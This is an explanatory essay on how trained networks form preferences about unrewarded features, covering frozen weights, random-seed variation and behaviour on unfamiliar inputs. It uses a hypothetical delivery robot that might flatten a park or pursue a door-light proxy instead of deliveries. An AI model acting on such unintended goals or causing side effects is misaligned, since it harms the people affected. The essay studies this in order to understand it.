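# What neural networks come to prefer about things their training never rewarded

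## The question, and what would count as an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which change during training. In the simplest form of training, developers supply inputs with correct answers and a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, often many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, there are no correct answers. Instead, the network acts, a rule or human judge scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Large models usually go through pretraining on a broad mass of text, images or video, and then fine-tuning, which adapts the network to a narrower job and often uses reinforcement learning.

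The reward depends on only a few features of the world. The trained network will act in a world with many more, and some of its actions will affect them. Does the network have preferences about those other features, and if so, what are they and where did they come from?

One example is a delivery agent, a network that steers a small robot around a town. It trains in shifts of 200 moves, and the reward for a shift is only the number of parcels delivered by the end. An *unrewarded variable* is any feature of the town that this number never depended on. The town has many, including the species of tree in the park across the river, the colour of the walls, and the music from the loudspeakers.

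### Indifference in the reward, indifference in the network

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) states the common view that reinforcement learning agents optimise the features in their reward function and are indifferent to anything accidentally left out.

That is true of the reward. A shift with ten parcels scores ten whether the park is full of oaks or full of stumps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the general point that an objective covering a single aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. But the agent is separate from the reward function. It is a set of weights that training adjusted until the parcels arrived, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) points out that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward at all. We therefore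 have to test whether the agent is also indifferent to trees.

Indifference could also do harm. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an indifferent agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage, so a delivery agent indifferent to trees would flatten the park to deliver one more parcel. To spare the park, the agent needs a preference of some kind. But an agent with a general preference for leaving things as they are would also resist changes made by nature or by other people.

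### Four ways for a variable to go unrewarded

Some variables never changed during training. The park had the same oaks in every shift, and the robot couldn't reach them. Other variables changed without affecting the reward. Some streets had blue walls and some had grey, and a parcel counted the same in both. Other things always changed together with the reward. Suppose a light over the customer's door came on at each delivery, and never without one in training. The reward would still count only parcels. Finally, some things, like the music, varied but had no bearing on parcels and were outside the robot's control.

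Only the wall colours give training something to push against. Suppose that early on the agent happens to like blue walls. A direct delivery takes 20 moves, so a shift without detours ends with ten parcels. When the agent goes round by the blue streets, each delivery takes 25 moves and the shift ends with eight. If it does each half of the time, the average is nine. A common training method, the policy gradient, makes actions more likely in proportion to how far they beat the average reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss as

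−E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to response y in situation x, and A is the reward for y relative to other rewards in the same situation. Here A is +1 for direct shifts and −1 for detours. The updates favour the direct routes until the liking for blue no longer pulls the robot off course. The result is *trained indifference*: the agent has no preference about wall colour because colour varied in training and pursuing it cost reward.

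Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, set up nearly this situation. Their agents move through small mazes towards a goal object of a certain colour and shape, for a reward of +1 on arrival and −0.1 for every other step. Some mazes also hold a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward. A five-step detour to look at it therefore costs 0.5, half of what the goal is worth. In the simplified model that Brown and Young fit to their agents, each object has a value v, and the agent reaches the goal with probability

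P(goal) = exp(v_goal) / (exp(v_goal) + exp(v_distractor) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Raising the distractor's value changes this probability at a rate of −P(goal) × P(distractor). If both values are 1, each object has a probability of 0.42 and the rate is about −0.18, so training lowers the distractor's value quickly. Once the agent goes for the goal 95% of the time and for the distractor 1% of the time, the rate is about −0.01, and the pressure has nearly gone.

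Training pushes against a preference only while that preference lowers reward. If a blue street and a grey street are equally long, preferring the blue one doesn't lower reward, so no update removes the preference. Training a network to ignore colour can therefore leave it with a preference for blue that breaks ties between equally good routes.

Training never put any such pressure on preferences about trees. Trees didn't affect how any shift went, so an agent that would love to fell oaks and an agent that would never touch one earned the same reward. The finished agent may well have no preference about trees, just because training never created one. This is *default indifference*, and from the outside it may look the same as the trained kind. But nothing in training worked against a preference about trees, so if one came in by another route, it would have stayed. The same goes for the music.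 An agent that strongly disliked jazz had no way to act on that dislike and never lost a parcel because of it.

The light is a harder case because training may build that preference. An agent that aims at lights and an agent that aims at deliveries make the same moves and collect the same ten points. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor raising this difficulty about frogs. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as a frog that snaps at flies, so it is unclear which of the two a frog is snapping at. The essay mainly argues against inferring that a kind of goal is likely because many goals of that kind fit the training. It replies to Fodor that there is no precise inner goal to discover, because goals are human abstractions from regularities in behaviour, and selection only has to produce the right behaviour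 in the situations a creature is likely to meet. That seems a fair answer to Fodor, but it is less reassuring about the delivery agent, which may one day find a light it can switch on without serving a customer. We can ask how the agent would behave then without settling whether it has a precise inner goal.

Robotics research already has a similar way of sorting these things. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent sees into four groups, according to whether the agent can control it and whether it helps to predict the reward. The walls the robot passes would count as controllable and irrelevant, and the music as uncontrollable and irrelevant. The light would count as relevant, because it predicts the reward exactly as well as the parcel does, and nothing in the training data would lead a predictor fitted to it to leave the light out.

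### What the agent might turn out to want

Now let the finished agent cross the river, with a saw and a bag of seedlings. Broadly, four things could happen.

The agent might be indifferent, felling or planting trees only where that helps a delivery. It might have an *extrapolated preference*, one that comes from what it learned about rewarded things. For instance, if most customers had hedges, the agent may have learned to head for greenery, and the park is very green. Or it might have a preference from before its delivery training. A network pretrained on human writing may have picked up a liking for old trees from the many people who express one, and the delivery training did nothing to discourage it. Finally, its behaviour might be too inconsistent to count as a preference. It might spare oaks in the morning and fell them in the afternoon, or choose oaks over pines, pines over birches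 and birches over oaks.

Watching the finished agent can't show whether a preference was extrapolated or inherited, because the robot spares oaks either way. To find out, researchers can run the same test on the network before its delivery training, or train several copies on different tasks and see whether the preference changes with the task. Brown and Young did the second, varying the goals across 298 agents. All 4.8 million weights of their agents were random at the start of the first stage, so preferences in that stage could not have been inherited from earlier training.

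Indifference also needs a tighter definition, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Suppose one route leaves oaks in the park and another leaves pines, both deliver ten parcels, and the agent takes each route half the time. If the agent is indifferent, adding an eleventh parcel to either route will make it choose that route. But it might also go on choosing either one, as a person torn between two careers stays torn after a small pay rise in one of them. Decision theorists call this second kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

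In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues distinguish indifference from a gap using the fact that indifference is transitive. If the agent were indifferent between pines with ten parcels and oaks with ten, and also between pines with ten and oaks with eleven, it would have to be indifferent between oaks with ten and oaks with eleven. But it wants parcels, so it prefers eleven, and at least one of those apparent ties must be a gap. They also trained small agents to have gaps, using a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In one grid, these agents consistently took a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1 when both runs were long, but chose at random between a long run with the coin worth 2 and a short run with the coin worth 1. This took a purpose-built reward, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training leaves gaps.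 The distinction still matters for the park, because one extra parcel is enough to make an indifferent agent fell the oaks, while an agent with a gap may still leave them standing.

### Reading preferences from choices

All of this treats preference as a matter of what the agent does, which is the usual approach in decision theory and avoids guessing at what a network feels. The details vary. For Thornley and colleagues an agent prefers X to Y only if it would choose X every time, so an agent that picks X in 60% of trials lacks a preference. Brown and Young use a graded measure. Each object gets a score, and the scores give the probability of choosing one object over another:

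P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The agent that picks X 60% of the time has a difference of about 0.4, which is a weak preference. The graded measure suits neural networks better, since their choices are usually a bit noisy. It also makes the bonus test usable. If one extra parcel is worth 3 points in the agent's other choices, then an agent with equal scores for oaks and pines should take the route with the extra parcel about 95% of the time. If its choices stay split near 50% instead, that suggests a gap.

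The scores come from pairwise tests. Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which one it reached first. There were 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and some had shapes no agent had met in training. An episode could also end after 200 steps with neither object reached. This third outcome matters because a forced choice between oaks and pines would yield a ranking even from an agent that would otherwise ignore both. Brown and Young fix the score of "neither" at zero, so a positive score means the agent tends to go for the object when the alternative is nothing, and a negative score means it mostly doesn't.

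Scores also expose incoherence, because no set of scores fits an agent that prefers oaks to pines, pines to birches and birches to oaks. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The scores correctly predicted which object was more popular 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that a network can have consistent preferences between unfamiliar pairs even when its training didn't require consistency. The agents were small, of a single design, and in one kind of maze, so the figure may not carry over to larger systems.

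*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a "value" in reinforcement learning is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle. Brown and Young's model instead uses values to measure how strongly an object attracts the agent.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

The reassuring claim that networks generalise conservatively can mean three things, which lead to different predictions about the park.

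It can mean that outputs revert to an average. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that on inputs unlike anything in the training data, a network's output often drifts towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. If the delivery agent did the same and 40% of its training moves were "forward", then in a strange enough park it would go forward about 40% of the time, whatever stood in front of it, which would not always be safe. This is a claim about outputs and involves no goal.

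The phrase can also mean that the policy, the network's way of choosing actions, stays near its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. Staying close conserves the network's earlier behavior, including any preference for oaks.

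In the last sense, the agent's existing goals stay as they are. *Value systematization*, an essay on how AI values might change, uses "conservatism" to mean preserving existing values and goals, and contrasts it with simplicity, the pull towards replacing many values with one broader value that covers them all. Suppose the delivery agent has come to value prompt parcels, undamaged parcels and polite customers. If it is conservative, it keeps those three values and still doesn't care about the trees. If the pull towards simplicity is stronger, the three might merge into something like the good of the town, which would include the trees in its park.

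## What happens to weights that receive no training signal

An agent can be indifferent to trees by default only if it had no preference about them to begin with. Every weight in a network has a value before training starts, usually a small random one, and the values that affect the agent's preferences about trees could remain after training.

For a very simple agent we can work out exactly what happens. It judges outcomes by a linear value,

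V = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where x₁ is the number of parcels delivered, x₂ is the number of door lights that came on, and x₃ is the number of trees added to the park (negative if the robot felled some). Each weight is the worth of one more unit of its feature, so the agent is indifferent to trees only if w₃ is zero. In training the robot couldn't reach the park, so x₃ was always 0. Every delivery had x = (1, 1, 0) and a reward of 1.

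### Why the starting value survives

Gradient descent lowers the squared error between the reward r and the value V. The slope of ½(r − V)² with respect to any weight is −(r − V) times that weight's feature, so each update is

w ← w + η(r − V)x,

where η is the step size. The update to the trees weight contains the factor x₃, which is 0, so that weight never moves. If all the weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first delivery takes w to (0.1, 0.1, 0) and the second takes it to (0.18, 0.18, 0). Each delivery removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the trees weight starts at 0.3, the same training ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). That agent would rather plant four trees, worth 1.2, than make a delivery worth 1. If the weight starts at −0.3, the agent would rather fell four trees.

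Every update is a multiple of some training input, so the total change in the weights is a sum of such multiples. The span of the inputs is the set of all such sums. A direction at right angles to every training input lies outside the span, and the weights don't change along it however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a "frozen subspace". A frozen direction can also mix features. The light always came on with the parcel, so the updates raise the parcel and light weights equally, and the difference between them stays the same. If the parcel weight starts at 0.4 and the light weight at 0, they end at 0.7 and 0.3.

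Advani and Saxe analyse linear networks with random inputs. When there are half as many examples as weights, half of the directions are frozen, but none are frozen once there are enough examples. More shifts beside the same unreachable park wouldn't help the delivery agent, because x₃ would be 0 in all of them.

Their equations also apply to features that varied only a little. Without noise, the gap between a weight and its correct value shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. If λ is 1 for parcels, the gap falls to 1% of its original size by time 4.6. If the robot reached the park so rarely that λ is 0.001 for trees, the same reduction takes until time 4,600. Training that stops when deliveries look good would leave nearly all of the 0.3 in place, even though the data contained some evidence that trees earn no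 reward.

A feature can also stay constant at a value other than zero. If x₃ counted the trees in the park, as a fraction of the usual number, it would be 1 in every shift and w₃ would receive updates. Most linear models also add a constant to every value, called a bias, which would have exactly the same effect as the trees during training. Moments with no delivery and no reward push the sum of w₃ and the bias to zero, but don't determine their individual values. If w₃ starts at 0.3 and the bias at 0, they end at 0.15 and −0.15. The two cancel as long as the number of trees stays the same, but doubling it raises the value by 0.15. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition for this problem, which is that some weighted sum of the inputs had the same value throughout training.

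### The smallest weights that fit

The three weights predict the rewards perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so there are infinitely many perfect fits. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, explain why gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point. It can only change the weights by linear combinations of the inputs, so it can reach only one perfect fit, whatever the step size.

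If the weights start at zero, the closest perfect fit is also the one with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm of (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 0.71. Adding a trees weight of 0.3 raises it to 0.77 without improving any prediction, so the smallest-norm solution gives trees no weight. This is probably the clearest argument for default indifference. But the weights (1, 0, 0), which place all the value on the parcel, have a larger norm of 1. The smallest-norm solution therefore gives half of the value to the light, which the developers never meant to reward.

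The light's share also depends on the scale of its feature. If the light registers as 2 and the parcel as 1, perhaps because the light is brighter in the robot's camera, every update raises the light's weight twice as much as the parcel's. Training from zero then ends at w = (0.2, 0.4, 0). The parcel contributes 0.2 to the value of a delivery and the light contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or 80% of the total. This agent would choose a light without a parcel over a parcel without a light.

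Gunasekar and colleagues use the same data, inputs of 1 and 2 with a target of 1, to show how the solution depends on the training method. If both weights start at 1, gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2), where the light supplies 40% of the value. Exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it, ends at (0.5, 0.25), where the light supplies half. The trees weight stays at its starting value under both methods because its gradient is zero. The result for trees is therefore fairly robust to the choice of method, but the split between parcel and light partly depends on it. In more complicated models, more factors affect the solution. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) includes random noise in the updates and the size of the steps among them.

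A small norm doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new inputs either. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) computed smallest-norm solutions for recognising handwritten digits. The solution for raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and got 1.2% of new digits wrong. When they first passed the images through a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved. They conclude that a small norm explains only a very small part of why networks generalise.

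### Weight decay and small leftovers

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, can remove the leftover 0.3 without any data about trees. The rewards keep raising the parcel and light weights, but no reward raises the trees weight. If the shrinkage is 0.1% per step, a trees weight of 0.3 falls to 0.11 after 1,000 steps and to 0.002 after 5,000. Weight decay also removes the frozen difference between the parcel and light weights, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 drift towards an equal split. From any starting point, the agent therefore ends up close to the smallest-norm solution, equally indifferent to trees and equally attached to the light.

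Izmailov and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black (zero) in the training data. Ordinary training with weight decay drove the weights on those pixels close to zero. Without weight decay, such weights keep their starting values, but the networks still performed about as well on corrupted images because the usual starting values are small. When the researchers varied the range of the starting weights from ±0.001 to ±1, networks with smaller ones performed better on most kinds of corruption.

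How much a small leftover weight matters depends on how the agent chooses. With a trees weight of 0.01, 100 planted trees are worth as much as one delivery. If two options deliver the same number of parcels but one adds a tree, an agent following the graded formula would choose the extra tree 50.25% of the time, and nobody would notice the preference. An agent that always takes the option with the highest value would choose the tree every time. Leftovers can also add up. If a new place differs from the training town in 10,000 untouched features, each by one unit and each with a random weight of typical size 0.01, their combined effect has a typical size of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, as much as a delivery.

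### One network and the average of many

A Bayesian starts by assigning each weight a prior, a distribution over its possible values. Updating on the data gives a posterior, which shifts probability towards values that predicted the data well. All values of w₃ predict the training rewards equally well, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for any first-layer weight whose input was always zero during training, if the prior treats the weight as independent of the others.

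If the prior for w₃ is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, then w₃ averages zero across many possible agents, but the individual agents are not indifferent to trees. About 20% of them have a weight above 0.25 and would rather plant four trees than make a delivery, and another 20% would rather fell four trees than make one. A developer who releases one agent gets one draw from this distribution, so the average of zero is no evidence that this particular agent is indifferent. Training from random starting weights without weight decay gives the same spread for w₃, because the weight keeps its random starting value.

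If the model isn't linear, even the average may not be indifferent. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. When such a unit receives w₃x₃, agents with a positive weight respond to an added tree and agents with a negative weight don't, so the responses no longer cancel. With the same prior, the average output is about 0.12 per tree. Izmailov and colleagues measured the practical effect by adding random noise to the digit images. A network with ordinary training classified 70.6% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 43.2% for an average over networks sampled from the posterior. The two did about equally well on clean images.

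### What the random seed changes

A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Copies of a model trained with different seeds may differ in any behaviour that the training data don't determine. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this happens in many kinds of model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data.

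A simple simulated epidemic gives the clearest example of how starting values matter. Early in an outbreak, the case numbers depend almost entirely on the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate, just as many pairs of parcel and light weights add up to 1. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model from different starting values of D, it matched the early cases equally well each time, but the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

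Fifty copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy also varied more on altered images even when the copies started from the same pretrained network. Among 30 copies of a larger classifier fine-tuned this way, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

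Their language experiment comes closer to measuring preferences. They fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all 100 did about equally well on the standard test. They then tested whether the models rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a woman than to the one about a man. The correlation between this tendency and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. Models that did about equally well on the task therefore stereotyped to very different degrees, and chance determined much of the difference. The relevant weights may still have been trained, since the pretraining text was full of such associations and seeds also change the order of the examples.

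Later studies find the same thing in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, though part of that difference came from randomness in generating the answers. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) recommends including the variation between seeds when comparing medical imaging models, which requires stronger evidence to call one better.

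Random seeds matter less where the data are informative. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds agree more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that models trained on politically unbalanced data showed the same overall pattern with all three seeds, although individual answers varied.

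### Where the linear result stops holding

The early layers of a deep network compute features from the raw input, later layers combine them, and training changes both. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the smallest-norm result is well established for fixed features, but that gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest-norm solution when the network learns its features.

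The smallest deep version of the delivery agent has one hidden unit, which computes h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃, and its value is V = a·h. Suppose a starts at 0.1, u₃ at 0.3, and the other two weights at zero. An extra tree then adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to V. Training never changes u₃, because x₃, the number of trees, is always zero. But it has to raise a along with u₁ and u₂ to predict the rewards, and with very small steps a ends at about 0.84. An extra tree now adds 0.25, more than eight times as much, even though the agent has seen no data about trees and the weight on trees hasn't changed. The equations that Advani and Saxe derive for deep linear networks have the same structure, with one changing number that multiplies every direction, including the frozen ones. Weight decay would still help here, since it shrinks u₃ too.

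Starting the later weights at zero isn't enough either. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network with a random, fixed first layer and a second layer that takes the smallest-norm solution. Two such networks with different first layers make equally large errors on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, can triple its error while barely affecting the other. The smallest-norm solution puts no weight on directions that the hidden features never took in training, and these directions needn't correspond to a recognisable category such as trees.

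New inputs can also switch on parts of the network that were inactive in training. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a hidden unit that always outputs zero affects the next layer in the same way as a pixel that is always black. The weights leading out of it get no signal from the data, but they begin to affect the next layer as soon as a new scene activates the unit. A real robot, however, sees trees through a camera, using internal features that overlap with those for hedges and green doors, so training may have changed its weights for trees.

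Still, something close to the linear result seems to hold for Brown and Young's maze agents, which learn their own features by reinforcement learning. In the model fitted to these agents, training on a goal moves the feature values along a single direction until the goal's total value reaches a target. In the simplest version, the features are equally prominent and don't overlap. If the target is 4, training on a red cross from zero raises red and cross to 2 each. Further training on a black cross starts from a total of 2, since cross is already at 2 and black is at 0, so it adds 1 to each. Red stays at 2 because the second stage didn't involve it, so the agent prefers red to black even though its latest goal was a black cross.

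The real agents behaved broadly like this. Features of the first goal kept their value through the second stage. A version of the model that used only the last stage predicted the agents' choices less well than the full model. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order probably matters less than the example suggests. With only one seed per agent, the experiment can't separate the effects of chance and training sequence for any single agent.

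A pretrained network also begins fine-tuning with nonzero weights, many of them the product of earlier learning. Weight decay may not have time to remove them. At a decay of 0.1% per step, a weight that receives no training signal would shrink only from 0.3 to 0.27 over 100 steps. Chance during fine-tuning can also affect the result, so *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated that stage with three seeds.

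## How networks behave on inputs unlike their training data

In the park, the delivery agent's camera will produce images unlike any from the streets, and the whole network will process them, including the weights that training changed. Researchers call inputs unlike anything in the training data out-of-distribution. Networks are usually expected to respond to them erratically, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

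Kang and colleagues found a more regular pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images made of thousands of pixels. The stranger the input, the closer the output tends to come to the optimal constant solution,

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

Here argmin gives the output f with the lowest average loss L over the N correct answers yᵢ in the training data. The inputs don't appear in the formula.

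The constant depends on the loss. Suppose a network estimates how many moves a delivery will take, and deliveries in training took 15, 20 or 25 moves equally often. With squared error, the constant is the average, 20. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation, and the constant is a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of about 4. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the constant is the class frequencies mentioned earlier.

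Kang and colleagues tested all three losses on eight datasets, which included Amazon reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. The strange inputs included sketches instead of photographs, blurred faces, and reviews by new customers. The image networks were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The review network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. To measure strangeness, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is always telling them apart. They then measured how far the predictions were from the constant, using KL divergence or squared error.

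Predictions moved towards the constant as inputs became less like the training data, fairly consistently across datasets, loss functions and network designs. The predicted spread grew, so the networks weren't just producing smaller numbers. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only new reviews that the network had misclassified, to increase the difference from the training data. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection may explain some of the movement towards the constant.

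### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds biases. After training, the matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, mostly those occupied by the training features. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. If each layer keeps 95% of a familiar signal and 50% of an unfamiliar one, then after six layers 74% of the familiar signal remains but only 1.6% of the unfamiliar one. The output then comes almost entirely from the biases, which are the same for every input.

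This explains why the output is constant, but not why it is the best constant. Kang and colleagues computed what the last layers produce when the signal entering them is zero, and the result was close to the best constant. Their theory for simplified deep networks is less conclusive, because in it the final bias depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between two classes. The bias is therefore near the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the rest of the data.

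The pattern also has exceptions. When the researchers made small changes to digit images, calculated to mislead the network, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated age moved toward the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but it predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

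### Choosing the default

Developers can make use of reversion by choosing a loss whose constant is a cautious action. In one test, a network could name one of ten classes for a photograph or abstain. A correct class earned +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. The network learned to predict the reward for each option and took the highest. For a photograph picked at random, the average reward for naming any particular class is

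0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so a network that reverts to its averages will abstain. As the researchers added noise, the predictions approached these values and the network abstained more often.

An ordinary classifier almost never abstained and guessed by default, because every photograph in its training had a correct class. Across four datasets, the classifier and the reward predictor earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Reversion to a constant output therefore produces caution only if the developers have arranged for that output to be a cautious one.

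### Straight lines away from the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found a very different pattern in simple networks of ReLU units, which pass on only positive inputs. Outside the range of the training data, the networks' outputs almost immediately became straight lines along any direction from the origin. Straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in the outputs. Each unit is either off or linear, so the output must eventually become a straight line, but this doesn't explain why it does so close to the data. Xu and colleagues trace this to training by gradient descent, and prove how quickly the output straightens for infinitely wide networks with two layers.

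*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learned x² from inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network's output continues at a slope of about 6, so it reaches roughly 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. The outputs of networks with GELU units, a smoother type that many transformers use, also grow without limit. One returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units levels off because each unit has a maximum output, but it need not revert to the best constant guess. Here that guess was the average training answer, about 3, and the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

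Xu and colleagues also show that a straight line is the correct continuation when the true relationship is linear and the training data vary in every direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input had stayed constant throughout training, as the number of trees in the park did. They add that a network may also extrapolate incorrectly when features are correlated, because some combinations are missing from the data. For example, camels might appear only in deserts. The door light that always came on with a parcel is another example of correlated features.

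When a network extrapolates in a straight line, its output never levels off. A slight preference for extra trees at the edge of the agent's experience can therefore outweigh deliveries once there are enough trees, just as a small leftover weight can.

Unfamiliar inputs already cause problems in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and has to estimate the value of actions missing from that record. According to *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), value networks tend to produce large values for extreme actions, which the agent is then likely to choose. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports a toy example in which the training actions filled a disc in the middle of a square, and the network greatly overestimated the value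 of actions outside the disc. Because of such an error, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will strongly prefer one it has never tried.

### Missing information and extreme values

Part of the difference comes from the network's design. Rocha and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, whereas an unrestricted numerical output can keep growing. Many networks also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's features and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the features doesn't change the result.

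Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer normalisation step keeps the average output of infinitely wide networks bounded, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. They also trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a structural measure, compared with 31% for a network without it. But normalisation can't fully explain reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw the signal fade in networks with and without it.

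The outputs of transformers may level off for reasons specific to that architecture. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that infer a mathematical function from examples in their input. As the numbers grew beyond the training range, the predictions settled at fixed upper and lower limits, whatever the function was. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that one kind of transformer for tables of data makes the same prediction for every sufficiently unusual query, but presents this as a limiting case that experiments only approach.

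How an input differs from the training data seems to matter at least as much as the network's design. Blur, fog and crude sketches remove the details that a network relies on, so the weights contribute little and the output depends mostly on the biases. Extreme values strengthen the signal instead. A door light ten times brighter than any in training produces a stronger signal through the weights that respond to door lights. The age network fits this account, since blur removed skin texture and speckled noise added more. The delivery agent would therefore probably revert in thick fog and extrapolate when it met a very bright light, and it could do both in the same park.

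### Language models and unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that when a pretrained language model gets an unfamiliar question, it defaults to the single response that best fits the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, rather than all the training data. During fine-tuning, the model can answer familiar examples with what it knows from pretraining. For unfamiliar ones, it can only learn what kind of answer such questions usually get.

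The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. In another test, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to reply this way to new questions it couldn't answer. When they instead gave this answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on how unfamiliar a question was.

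The result also held for reinforcement learning. Each question had four options, and the model received a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess earned 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when that reward was 0.

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, often with a reward that treats refusals and mistakes the same, so a guess can never score worse than a refusal. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on mathematics problems. Afterwards, the models refused at most 8% of the unanswerable problems in one test set. The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded only refusals on those. Three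 of the models then refused about 80% or more of those test problems, though the smallest refused only 4%. The change spread to factual questions, where one model's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%.

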